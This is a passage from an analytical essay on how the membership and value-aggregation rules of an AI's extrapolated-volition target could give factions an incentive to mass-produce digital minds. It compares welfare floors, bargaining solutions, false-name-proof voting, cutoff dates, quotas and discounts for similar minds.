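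Inspectors would also need to recognize a good life from the outside. Bostrom and Shulman propose that digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time above a "zero point", where experiences are neither good nor bad. But they add that telling pleasure from pain in current AI systems is difficult even conceptually. If inspectors relied on minds' self-reports, factions could train the minds to report happiness. If inspectors looked for some internal signal of pleasure, factions could build the simplest system that produced it. A faction might also run minds for a single hour that they sincerely enjoy and then switch them off, so the floor would have to specify how long a good life must last.

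### What happens to the minds after the count?

Once the designers have fixed the target, keeping a mind alive no longer adds to its faction's weight, but running it still costs money. The 492 billion minds in the main example would cost about $1.5 trillion a year to run if each were the size of a small language model, and nearly $1,000 trillion if each were the size of a human brain. Their makers might put some to work but would have no use for most of them.

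Similar problems arise with minds made for work. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to frequent deletion of "obsolete" minds, so most lives could be very short even though each mind could have lived much longer. If dying young is a serious loss, they argue, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources to extend their lives. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next summary, notes that switching off an emulation after use is in a sense killing a person.

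Hanson takes a milder view when other copies survive. In *The Age of Em*, ems often split off a "spur", a copy that does a few hours of work and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Ems see ending a spur as a decision about whether to remember those hours. In 1994 Hanson compared this loss of memory to forgetting a party because of drink. If a faction copied a willing member for one day and then deleted the copy, the member's life would continue almost unchanged. The comparison fails for a newly designed mind with no surviving original, because that mind would lose everything.

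Deletion might be easy to avoid. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. They suggest that it could be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running cost on storage. Minds could also run more slowly instead of being deleted. If cost is proportional to speed, running all 492 billion brain-sized minds at a millionth of human speed would cost about $1 billion a year. Each would experience very little until someone could afford to run it faster.

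The minds might also protect themselves, because the AI would take their wishes into account. In the main example, they would hold about 98% of the total weight, so if most of them wanted to keep living, an AI that followed the combined wishes of everyone in the base would have a strong reason to keep them alive. But each faction might prefer minds that cared only about its cause, since a wish to survive would compete with that cause for resources. If the AI made the world extremely rich, supporting the minds would take only a tiny share, and a faction would lose little by creating minds that also wanted to live. The minds would be in more danger if the AI adopted one side's values outright, because the losing side's minds would then depend on the winners' goodwill.

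Most of the welfare at stake could come after the count. Suppose the 492 billion minds run for one year before the count and some then live for another 50 years at human speed. In the table, a good year counts as 1 and a bad year as −1.

| Before the count | After the count | Total welfare, in billions of good years |
|---|---|---|
| One bad year | Deleted | −492 |
| Stored, never run | Still stored | 0 |
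| One good year | Deleted | 492 |
| One bad year | 50 good years | 24,108 |
| One good year | 50 good years | 25,092 |
| One good year | 50 bad years | −24,108 |

A welfare floor that covered only the first year would therefore miss most of what matters. The minds' welfare depends more on who controls them after the count and whether those controllers have a reason to treat them well.

The rule could instead require factions to pay for the later years in advance. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce babies every few minutes, one response would be to make parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. Suppose a faction had to deposit enough to run each new mind for 50 years after the count, at the same annual cost as in the first year. Each mind would then cost 51 times as much, and the two factions would create about 1.8 billion minds instead of 492 billion.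 Someone who held the total view might regret this, because there would be 92 billion years of life instead of 492 billion. But if the deposit were not refundable, no faction could save money by deleting its minds right after the count.

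## Can the way values are combined take away the reward for numbers?

Welfare floors and deposits make each mind more expensive, but factions that can pay still gain influence by making more. Designers might instead keep membership open and change how the AI combines values, so that extra members give a faction little or no extra influence. In the contest model, influence is proportional to numbers, which is true of some methods of combining values but far from true of others.

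### Adding up preferences

The simplest method scores each possible future by how much each mind would like it, adds up the scores, and picks the future with the highest total. Suppose nine minds share one cause, a single opponent has another, and the AI divides one unit of resources between them, giving a to the nine minds' cause and 1 − a to the opponent's. If each mind's satisfaction is proportional to what its cause gets, the total is 9a + (1 − a), which is highest when a is 1. The nine minds' cause gets everything, as it would if only two minds supported it. This is majority rule, under which two equal factions in the contest model spent as much as the whole prize was worth.

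The result is less extreme if each additional unit of resources adds less satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction is the square root of a cause's share, the nine get about 99%. If satisfaction is −1/a, where a is the cause's share, it levels off faster and the nine get 75%. But factions choose which minds to make, and they would avoid minds that were easy to satisfy.

Factions might also make minds with stronger wishes. If the AI weights wishes by their strength, one mind that cares a thousand times as much as usual counts as much as a thousand ordinary ones. Designers could prevent this by scoring outcomes for every mind on the same scale, from 0 for that mind's worst outcome to 1 for its best. Each mind would then have about the same influence, and factions would go back to competing by making more minds.

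### Nash bargaining with copies

The mathematician John Nash proposed a method in 1950 that needs no common scale. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if the talks failed. It then picks the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that point. Multiplying one mind's scores by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the best agreement stays the same. A faction therefore gains nothing by making minds with stronger wishes.

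It still gains by making more of them. Suppose k minds share a cause, one mind opposes them, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. Each of the k minds gains a, because they all want the same thing, and the opponent gains 1 − a. The AI maximises:

product = aᵏ × (1 − a)

At the maximum, a small change in a makes no difference to the product, so:

k × aᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − a) = aᵏ

Dividing both sides by aᵏ⁻¹ gives k(1 − a) = a, and therefore:

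a = k / (k + 1)

Under Nash bargaining, one mind against one gets a share of 0.5, nine against one get 0.9, and 99 against one get 0.99. With several factions, each faction's share is its number of members divided by the total number of minds, which is the share formula in the contest model. Nash bargaining would therefore leave the main example unchanged, at 492 billion new minds.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved a more general connection between copying and bargaining power. Nash required that bargainers in identical positions get identical results. Dropping that requirement also allows weighted solutions, in which one side's gain counts for more in the product. Kalai showed that these are exactly the solutions produced by replicating the bargainers in Nash's original version. Making nine copies of a mind is therefore mathematically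 the same as giving it nine times the bargaining power.

Modelling the negotiations step by step gives a similar result. In Vidal-Puga (2005), *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, each group agrees on a proposal, and then a lottery selects one group's proposal, with larger groups more likely to win. If another group rejects it, everyone may start again, or the proposing group may have to leave. In the paper's example, two people can earn one unit only by agreeing, and each would get half. If a third person who contributes nothing joins the second person's side, that side's share rises to two thirds, which equals k/(k + 1) when k is 2.

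But the newcomer keeps one twelfth of the unit, so the second person's own share grows only from six twelfths to seven. As in the Easter Island model, extra members help less when each wants something for themselves. If ten people with separate wants divided a unit by Nash's method, each would get a tenth, and nobody would gain by bringing in another person who wanted a share of their own.

### When a faction bargains as one

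People can get less by bargaining as a group. Suppose three people can earn one unit only if all of them agree. If they bargain separately, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, that party gets half, so each partner gets a quarter. This is the *joint-bargaining paradox*, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership* repeats a common explanation, that treating a group as a single bargainer reduces its members' several "rights to talk" to one. The paper also studies what happens when members can leave their group and bargain alone. In this example, either partner would leave, because a third is more than a quarter.

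The paradox suggests a way to remove the reward for copies. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) analyses a version of Nash's method that weights each member's gain by one divided by the size of the group. If nine like-minded minds get a share a, each contributes a factor of a^(1/9), and the nine factors multiply to a. The AI therefore maximises a(1 − a), and the nine together get half, the same as one of them would have got alone.

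If each group counted once, a faction would make its minds look like separate groups. Nine minds that passed for three groups would get three quarters of the influence against a single opponent. The designers would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately, as they would with any discount for similar minds. The rule would also give a cult of fifty people as much influence as a religion of a billion.

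Some rules compromise between counting members and counting groups. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α. If α is 1, bargaining power is proportional to size, and if α is 0, size makes no difference. The table applies this to the main example, in which each faction has 4 billion founders and V would pay for a trillion minds.

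| α | Share of a faction with nine times as many members as its rival | New minds per faction | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 246 billion | 0.49V |
| 0.5 | 75% | 121 billion | 0.24V |
| 0.1 | 55% | 21 billion | 0.04V |
| 0.016 | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A low α would prevent most of the waste, but to stop this race completely, the designers would have to make the AI give almost no weight to a group's size. A group of 7.2 billion living people would then get barely more than a group of 800 million.

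So far, we have assumed that no group can achieve anything without the others' agreement. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that bargaining as one can benefit a group when this assumption doesn't hold. In a three-person example that Vidal-Puga discusses, two partners do slightly better bargaining as a unit than separately (1.25 each instead of 1.22) if together they could earn 2.5 without the third person. They do slightly worse if they could earn only 2.

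*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) treats what a group could get by itself as a minimum that any agreement must meet. Suppose one mind faces nine opponents but could secure 60% of the resources by building its own AI. Ordinary Nash bargaining would give it 10%, and the minimum would raise its share to 60%. This rule could protect a small faction from being outbred, but only if the faction was already powerful.

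### Threats made to order

Nash's method also depends on the disagreement point. In Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, which he devised for people unsure which ethical theory is right, delegates bargain over decisions. In the original version, if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this *random-dictator baseline* gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others, even though it seems fair because a group with 1% of the delegates has a 1% chance of winning. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023.

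His example has 1% of the population wanting to create Hell for everyone else, where Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Score Heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and Hell as −100, and suppose that any of the other 99% would choose Heaven for everyone. An ordinary person's expected score from the lottery is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would therefore rather get nothing than take part in the lottery. The 1% could demand the entire future in return for not building Hell, and everyone else would be better off accepting. The 1% might not get all of it, because the delegates could divide the gains from avoiding the lottery in other ways, but even a small share of those gains would be far more than a group that size would normally get.

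One reader of Cederborg's post doubted that this would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and would have few votes, and because people who advocate eternal torture are probably confused and would change their minds on reflection. Both objections are weaker if factions can make minds, since a faction could manufacture fanatics and try to design them to still want Hell after any amount of reflection.

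With 8 billion ordinary people in the base, 80 million such minds would be enough to bring the expected score down to zero. At the earlier estimate of $3 a year for a mind the size of a small language model, they would cost $240 million a year. If Hell were a million times as bad as Heaven is good, 8,000 minds would be enough. The makers would not have to want Hell themselves, because they could create minds that sincerely wanted it but would accept the makers' cause as a substitute. This would be extremely reckless, since the lottery might take place, and minds that refused the substitute would endanger their makers too.

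The same reader suggested that engineered minds, unlike evolved ones, might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, a faction would need 8 billion fanatics to have the same effect. But the threat would be against living humans, who could still suffer as much as they can now.

Cederborg replied that the flaw does not depend on who is in the population, because this form of CEV always gives the most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others. He also thinks nobody is likely to use this form of CEV now that people know about the flaw. Yudkowsky agrees that designers should not start from a random-dictator baseline.

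Cederborg suggests a more general fix. The AI would take into account a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of including it. Fanatics could then no longer threaten Steve. They could still outnumber him on questions that aren't about any particular person, such as how to use distant galaxies. The rule would therefore prevent the worst kind of race without affecting the ordinary kind.

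### Acting only on near-unanimous agreement

CEV would act only where extrapolated wishes agree, so adding members would help a faction block everyone else more than it would help the faction impose its own will. Suppose 8 billion people agree on some question, and a new faction that disagrees has no members except the minds it creates.

| Agreement needed before the AI acts | Minds needed to block the 8 billion | Minds needed to overrule them |
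|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 8 billion | just over 8 billion |
| 90% | 890 million | 72 billion |
| 99% | 81 million | 792 billion |
| 100% | 1 | impossible |

If the AI needs 90% support to act, blocking a proposal takes about an eightieth as many minds as overruling an objection. If one faction wanted the AI to act and another wanted to prevent it, the first would have to add nine minds for every one its rival added. With equal resources, the first faction would probably give up early, so the race might waste less than a race for proportional shares. But the AI would do less for everyone. Suppose everyone now supports 100 proposals, and each new bloc large enough to block would independently object to a tenth of them. Ten blocs would leave about 35 proposals, and 50 would probably leave none.

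According to Arbital, if the AI finds no agreement on anything, the designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate people's wishes and should reconsider it. A faction might therefore block everything in the hope that the designers would choose a method it liked better.

Strict unanimity removes the ordinary reward for numbers, because a faction needs only one member to block any outcome. But it creates an incentive to add minds that are harder to satisfy. Suppose two factions are dividing a unit of resources, and the AI picks the most even split that every mind prefers to nothing. Each faction would get half. One faction then creates a single mind that would sincerely rather have nothing than accept less than 90% for its side. That mind would block an even split, while the other faction would still prefer 10% to nothing, so the AI divides the unit 90 to 10.

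If both factions create such a mind, no split is acceptable and neither gets anything. This is a game of *chicken*, in which each player wants to be stubborn only if the other is not. A human negotiator who threatens to walk away may be bluffing, and an AI that extrapolated their wishes would notice. But if the mind meant its threat, the AI could not dismiss it as a bluff. Each faction would want to create its stubborn mind first and let its rival know.

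Requiring 90% agreement instead of 100% would prevent a single stubborn mind from blocking a decision, but a faction could still block it by creating 890 million such minds. The designers would have to choose between rewarding numbers and rewarding stubbornness.

Arbital compares how CEV accounts for strength of feeling with the parliamentary model, where a delegate can use most of their limited influence on one decision. A small minority that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should therefore be able to prevent it, because few other people would gain much from the cruelty. Factions could exploit this by making minds that care about only one issue. If 8 billion people spread their influence evenly over 100 issues, 80 million single-issue minds could have as much influence on one issue as those 8 billion people. People could move some of their influence to that issue, but they would have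 less for the other 99.

Arbital describes a safeguard for the case where most of humanity turns out to be selfish. After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI checks whether the project's contributors would accept the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would reject it, the AI tries again without any minds that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely or follows some other agreed plan.

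This could also help against manufactured minds, since a mind that wanted only its own side's victory might fail the test. But the contributors are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow, so a faction whose minds were reasonably considerate could still take most of the future by outnumbering everyone else.

### Voting rules that ignore extra votes

Fake accounts are a problem for online voting, as they are for cryptocurrency airdrops. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by casting extra votes under other identities. Majority rule fails this test, because an extra vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win.

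Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules pass if they must also satisfy participation (nobody is ever better off not voting) and neutrality (the rule treats all options alike). The only rules that qualify are close to random. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and, if every voter prefers the same one, chooses that option. If not, it flips a fair coin between the two.

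Under such a rule, a billion votes against one lead to the same coin flip as one vote against one. Even if everyone ranked the same option first out of ten, it would appear in only a fifth of the possible pairs, so it could win at most 20% of the time. Arbital suggests a coin flip when two people want different kinds of juice and only one kind is available, but few people would want to settle an AI's goals that way.

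Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, proved that no deterministic rule can satisfy false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality together when voters may rank the options in any order. This holds even under a weaker definition of false-name-proofness, which rules out only gains from repeating the same vote. Repeating a vote corresponds to making exact copies of a mind. Conitzer's definition also covers casting different votes, as a faction might do by designing minds with various values.

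The proof starts by giving a voter, Ann, a copy who ranks the options exactly as she does:

1. False-name-proofness means that Ann must like the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it.
2. Participation means that the copy must like the result with its vote at least as much as the result without it.
3. Ann and the copy have the same ranking, with no ties, so the two results must be the same option.

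Adding a copy therefore never changes the result. The rule can depend on which rankings people hold, but not on how many people hold them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti then show that the rule cannot depend on voters' names either, because a copy with a different name can take Ann's place without affecting the result.

Suppose there are two options, and Ann wants one while Bob wants the other. The rule has to pick a winner, say Ann's option. If Ann and Bob swap preferences, the same option must win, because names do not matter. But swapping preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels on the options, so a neutral rule would have to pick the other one, and no rule can do both. With more options, the same contradiction arises for a ring of voters whose rankings are rotations of one another.

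A rule can remove the reward for numbers by favouring one option. For example, it could keep a default unless everyone prefers the alternative. Adding copies would then make no difference, and nobody would be worse off for voting. This is strict unanimity again, and it gives an advantage to whoever prefers the default.

Another exception arises when voters decide several yes-or-no issues and their preferences are *separable*, meaning that a voter's view on each issue does not depend on how the others turn out. Bonifacio and Fioravanti note that two simple rules then work: approve anything that at least one voter wants, or approve only what every voter wants. The first might suit harmless personal choices, such as which pizza toppings should exist, and the second might suit anything dangerous. If designers used both, someone would have to decide which issues were dangerous.

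Many important issues are not separable. Bonifacio and Fioravanti imagine a hiring committee whose members would happily employ either of two professors, but expect chaos if the department hires both. Likewise, a faction might want the AI to build either a city or a nature reserve on a piece of land, but not both. If voters can have any such preferences, no deterministic rule meets the conditions while also treating issues alike, looking only at each voter's favourite combination, and allowing every combination to win.

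Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe a rule that counts each different combination of choices once, however many voters submit it, and approves an issue if more than half of those combinations include it. A faction gains nothing under this rule by adding exact copies of its members, but it can gain by adding near-copies. Suppose people submit five different combinations, two of which include a nature reserve. A faction could add two minds that want the reserve but differ on minor issues, so that each submits a new combination. The reserve would then win by four to three, even if billions of people had submitted the three combinations without it.

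### Making extra votes expensive

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied elections between two options in which a voter's first vote is free and each further one costs c. Victory is worth 1 to each voter. The best false-name-proof rule makes the leading option's chance of winning:

chance = 1/2 + c × (margin in votes)

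The chance cannot go above 1, and if everyone agrees, their option is certain to win. An extra vote raises the chance that a voter's option wins by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to four wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by five to two wins 95% of the time. In large electorates the margin is rarely close enough for chance to matter, so the majority almost always wins.

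The rule works much worse if voters can share costs. Ten supporters who split the cost of an extra vote each pay only a tenth of c, but all of them benefit. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups, and it responds only weakly to the number of supporters. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and two-thirds chance of supporting a given option, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

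This case is more relevant because a faction is a group that shares costs. If a faction acts as one and values victory at V, it gains nothing by adding minds as long as each one raises its chance of winning by no more than c/V, which is one trillionth in the main example. Under that limit, a majority of 6 billion founders facing 2 billion would have only a 50.4% chance of getting its way. If minds took 62.5 times as many resources to create, the point at which a welfare floor ended the race in the main example, the rule could give the majority a 75% chance, the same as its share of the founders. The AI can therefore pay attention to numbers without encouraging factions to increase them if minds take enough resources to create.

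### Are new minds like fake votes?

If one person votes from ten accounts, ignoring nine of the votes wrongs nobody, but ten minds are ten individuals, even if one of them paid for the others. A rule that counts a billion votes as one makes sense when they might all come from the same computer, but it is much harder to justify when a billion people really do agree.

CEV also differs from an election. Minds could not gain by voting dishonestly, and the AI would have more information than the rankings that the voting theorems use. It might therefore find compromises that no ballot could express, and it is not limited to Conitzer's near-random rules.

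However, the argument about Ann and her copy also applies if the AI measures strength of feeling or uses a lottery instead of holding a vote. Suppose a method of combining values never lets a faction gain by making a loyal mind, and never makes that mind worse off by counting it. The faction and the mind want the same result, so if counting the mind helped their cause, the faction would gain by making it, and if counting it hurt their cause, the mind would be better off uncounted. Counting the mind therefore cannot change how well their cause does. This means designers cannot give loyal newcomers influence over the shared cause without rewarding whoever made them. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that people share their vote with their duplicates avoids that reward by giving the duplicates only influence taken from the original.

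The argument applies only to goals that a mind shares with its makers. A mind's wish to go on living, or to be free of pain, is its own, and the AI could give it full weight without helping the faction's cause. Designers could therefore let new minds influence how the AI treats them but not what it does with the rest of the future. Factions would then have a reason to make the two hard to separate, for example by creating minds that could be happy only if their side won.

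## Which membership rules would remove the incentive, and are they fair to the minds left out?

A faction gains by creating a loyal mind if that mind's weight helps their shared cause, whatever method the AI uses to combine values. Designers who want to prevent a race therefore have to limit newcomers' weight through the membership rule. They can compare the possible rules by how much a faction gains from one more mind under each.

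In the main example, each of two factions has 4 billion founders, and V equals the cost of a trillion minds. Under an open rule, the first new mind raises its faction's share by about one part in 16 billion, a gain worth 62.5 times the mind's cost. To stop the race completely, a rule has to push that gain below the cost. The faction calculations below are illustrations using the same contest model.

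### Closing the list at a date

If designers announce a closing date for membership in advance, factions can still race until then. Short notice might not reduce the number of new minds much, because a mind that has to run for only a month costs about a twelfth as much as one that runs for a year, so each faction could make about twelve times as many for the same money. A shortage of chips would probably limit them before they made that many, which would favour whoever already owned the most hardware.

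If the cutoff date for membership has already passed, factions gain nothing by rushing to make more minds. They might still have guessed that a cutoff was coming and made minds early, as people created accounts before cryptocurrency giveaways. If both factions had seen a 5% chance that their new minds would count, each would have made 8.5 billion, and together they would have spent 1.7% of V. The safest cutoff is a date before anyone could have made a qualifying mind. Designers then wouldn't have to work out when each digital mind began, which could be difficult if factions forged their records.

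Some members will die after the cutoff date for membership but before the target is fixed. If their weight disappeared, a faction could gain by killing its rival's members. When two factions are equal in size, removing one rival member helps a faction as much as adding one of its own. Designers could avoid this incentive by passing a dead member's weight to heirs.

### Quotas and caps

Designers could let each faction add up to a fixed number of new minds instead of excluding newcomers. With a quota of 4 billion, both factions in the main example would fill it, because even the last mind would be worth about 31 times what it took to create. They would keep equal shares and use only 0.8% of V.

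The difficulty is deciding what counts as a faction. If one side registered as ten factions, it could add 40 billion minds and take 85% of the weight. A quota of one newcomer per founder would remove the reward for splitting up. Wealth would still matter. If two factions had the same number of founders, but one could afford to fill its quota and the other could not afford any new minds, the richer faction would get two thirds of the weight.

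A cap on newcomers' total weight has a different weakness. Suppose all newcomers together share a fixed weight w, and founders share the rest. The factions still compete for the newcomers' part, so they spend:

total spending = (n − 1)/n × wV

If w is 10% and there are two factions, each makes 25 billion minds and together they spend 5% of V. This is about a tenth of what they would spend under an open rule, but each founder counts 56 times as much as each newcomer.

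A fixed pool could also start a race that an open rule would not. If only one newcomer existed, it would hold the whole 10%, as much weight as 889 million founders combined. Designers could fix this by giving newcomers the same weight as everyone else until their combined weight reached 10%, then dividing that 10% among them. The main example would turn out the same, but a race would no longer start when V was small.

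If the cap instead admitted a fixed number of newcomers, first come, first served, factions would race to fill the places. If there were 8 billion places, a faction that filled them all would hold 75% of the weight.

### One share per founder

Another rule would give each founder one share, to be divided among the founder and any copies. Dearnaley proposes this in *3. Uploading* for people who copy their minds onto computers. If the process destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote. If the biological person survives, or the upload copies itself, all the versions of that person divide one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. Shulman and Bostrom suggested the same division, but only for voting power.

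A faction gains nothing from a loyal copy under this rule, and it loses if the copy changes sides. Suppose a founder makes one copy, which gets half of the founder's share and has a 10% chance of joining the rival faction. The founder's faction would lose 5% of that share on average. People might still copy themselves to get more work done or for company, but they would have no reason to do it for influence.

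The rule must specify who may divide a share. If every copy automatically got an equal part, someone could steal a founder's file, change its values and run 99 copies, which would together get 99% of the founder's share. Requiring the founder's consent would prevent this if nobody could force or fake that consent.

Dividing moral worth among copies is much harder to defend than dividing votes. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. On that view, a hundred copies in pain are a hundred times as bad as one, and an AI that treated each as a hundredth of a person would neglect nearly all of their suffering. Designers could divide the copies' influence over the future while giving each copy's welfare full weight.

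### Permits and bonds

Besides the bond for offspring's needs, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that societies could limit very fast reproduction with a quota of permits.

Suppose designers auctioned 8 billion permits in the main example, each allowing one newcomer to count. The final population would be 16 billion whoever won the auction, so each permit would be worth one part in 16 billion of V. A faction could pay up to 61.5 times the cost of making a mind for each permit and still break even. The permits could sell for about 0.49V in total, almost as much as the factions would have spent on an open race. But the seller could share that money among everyone, and only 0.8% of V would go into making minds. An auction can therefore prevent most of the waste, but it lets the richest faction buy the most weight.

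Refundable bonds work only if they are very large, because a faction that gets its money back loses only the interest it could have earned. At 5% interest, a one-year bond would have to be 1,230 times the cost of a mind to stop the race in the main example, or $1.23 million for a mind that cost $1,000. With a refundable bond covering 50 years of running costs, factions would still create about 135 billion new minds, compared with 1.8 billion under the earlier nonrefundable deposit for the same period.

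### Discounts for similar minds

Designers could also give less weight to minds that resemble one another. Writers on forums have suggested such discounts for uploads, and computer scientists have developed related methods for other purposes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a way to reduce the weight of near-duplicate answers that people compare when an AI system learns from their preferences. A membership rule would instead discount the people whose preferences are counted.

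Near-copies can evade a rule that detects only exact copies. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) therefore starts from a measure of distance between items and sets requirements for weighting them. Every item should get some weight, items close together should get similar weights, small changes should have small effects, and adding a near-copy should barely affect items far away. The requirements do not settle how to measure distance, so designers would have to choose which differences between minds matter.

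Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any measure of distance. One version has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold and call two items neighbours if they are closer than that.
2. Put items that have exactly the same neighbourhood into one class, give every class equal weight, and divide each class's weight among its members.
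3. Repeat this for all thresholds up to some maximum and average the results.

For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cara are so different that they never become neighbours, and each has a third of the weight. Cara then makes nine copies, which differ from her and from one another by 5% of the maximum distance. If all thresholds are equally likely, the ten Caras count separately at 5% of thresholds and as one person at the other 95%. Together they get 36% of the weight, compared with 83% if everyone counted equally, and a million Caras would get only 37%.

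The limit depends on how different the copies are. If they differed by half the maximum distance, a million copies would get 67%, and if they differed by more than the maximum, they would get almost everything. A faction could therefore raise its share by varying traits it did not care about, such as favourite colours, while keeping its goals the same.

Comparing only goals would defeat this trick, but it would also give less weight to people who really agree. Berriaud and colleagues tested their method on a simulated news feed of 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users. An attacker added 20 variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's posts took up nearly half of the feed. The method cut this to about the share of a few independent posts, but it also reduced the weight of the six similar posts because it treated honest agreement the same way as copying.

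A simpler discount would give k similar minds a combined weight of √k. Applied to whole factions, this is the earlier bargaining rule with α at 0.5. That rule halved the waste, but it would give 4 billion founders only as much weight as 63,000 unrelated people. If designers counted founders individually and discounted only newcomers, each faction would stop after making about 1,000 near-copies, which would have a combined weight of about 31.

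The race would restart if factions could disguise similar minds as unrelated groups. A thousand similar minds weigh about 32, but if they pass for ten unrelated groups of 100, each group weighs 10 and together they weigh 100. Suppose designing a convincing new group costs as much as making 100 minds. A group of 100 then costs as much as 200 ordinary minds and adds 10 to the faction's weight, so each unit of weight costs 20 times as much as under an open rule. Each faction would make 85 billion minds in 850 million groups, and together the factions would spend 0.34V. The race would end only if designing a group cost as much as making about 1,000 minds.

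The next table compares the rules in the main example.

| Rule | New minds | Spent on making them | How a faction could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 492 billion | 0.49V | Make more minds |
| Closed, date announced in advance | Up to 492 billion | Up to 0.49V | Make minds before the date |
| Closed, date already past | 0 | 0 | Guess the date early |
| Quota of 4 billion per faction | 8 billion | 0.01V | Split into several factions |
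| Newcomers share 10% of the weight | 50 billion | 0.05V | Compete for the 10% |
| One share per founder | 0 | 0 | Steal or coerce founders' shares |
| Auction of 8 billion permits | 8 billion | 0.01V, plus up to 0.49V for permits | Outbid the rival |
| Square-root discount on whole factions | 242 billion | 0.24V | Disguise similar minds |

The incentive disappears completely only if membership is limited to minds that existed by a past date, or if each founder's share is divided among its copies. A quota or an auction removes most of the waste. Dividing shares has an advantage over a cutoff date because a founder's copies keep some influence.

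### Copies that change, new designs and children

After decades of living separately, two copies of a founder might disagree about almost everything, yet each would still have half a share. Identical twins also begin as one embryo, and hardly anyone thinks they should share a vote.

Designers could give a copy a full share only after it had lived independently for 18 years. Each mind would then need 18 times the resources of one that ran for a year, but each faction in the main example would still make about 9.9 billion minds, and together the factions would spend 0.36V. Designers would also have to specify whether the 18 years were calendar years or years as the mind experienced them, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could live through 18 years in less than a week.

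A mind with a wholly new design has no founder to inherit from. RogerDearnaley and Herd explain in *After Alignment* that Dearnaley's system gives such minds no vote. Makers could instead give these minds part of their own shares, but the portions might be small. If a company's thousand owners divided their shares equally with a billion virtual friends, each friend would have about a millionth of a share.

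One proposal from a forum debate would give every distinct AI model one share, to divide among all its copies and successors. A faction would then gain nothing by copying a model, but it could still gain by making a new one. At the earlier price of $3 for a mind the size of a small language model, V in the main example is $3 trillion. If a distinct model cost $1 million, nobody would make one for influence. But if a slightly retrained model counted as distinct and cost $100, each faction would make 3.5 billion of them, and the factions would together spend 23% of V. In this example, the race stops only if a new model costs more than about $190.

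Human children are a problem for any rule that closes membership on a set date. About 130 million are born each year, so a cutoff 15 years before the target is fixed would leave out nearly 2 billion people. Parents could divide their shares with their children, but this would favour small families. Each member of a family with two parents and one child would have two thirds of a share, compared with one third in a family with two parents and four children.

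An exception for human births would leave a much slower race. If one of two equal factions grew by 1.7% a year, as Quebec's population did during its 19th-century boom, and the other did not grow, the first would have 58% of the members after 20 years. The exception might become harmful if people found a way to produce human children much faster.

Another forum suggestion would apply one test to all new minds, however they came into existence. A new mind would get its own share only if making it was about as slow and expensive as raising a child to 18, and its eventual opinions were about as hard to predict as the child's. This avoids privileging biological births. But it would exclude a digital mind whose maker could reliably choose its values, even though the mind had no control over that.

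### The case for including every mind

Moret argues that an aggregated value target should include every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret first imagines two versions of CEV, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI and one that extrapolates only men's wishes. Either could turn out well, since the executive, for example, might decide on reflection to care equally about everyone. But most people would reject both if it were possible to include all humans, because everyone left out would depend on the goodwill of those included. Moret thinks that including only existing humans puts animals and digital minds in the same position.

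They may be in more danger than the humans in those examples. People tend to care less about beings that are unlike them, and Moret cites factory farming as evidence of how badly they can treat them. Digital minds are also easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. If an AI used them for research or entertainment across many planets, they could suffer far more than everyone on Earth has so far. Moret would therefore include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

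Under this proposal, newcomers join the base as soon as they exist. The AI acts on the combined wishes of all beings currently alive, then updates the base before it acts again. Moret rejects having the AI aim to satisfy whoever will exist after each action, because it could then create huge numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes. If the AI is guided only by the wishes of existing members, those members can foresee this danger and avoid it.

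That protection starts only when the AI starts running. Until then, factions can create whatever minds they like, and all of them will be in the base from the beginning. Moret's rule is therefore an open rule during that period, so it would not prevent a population race.

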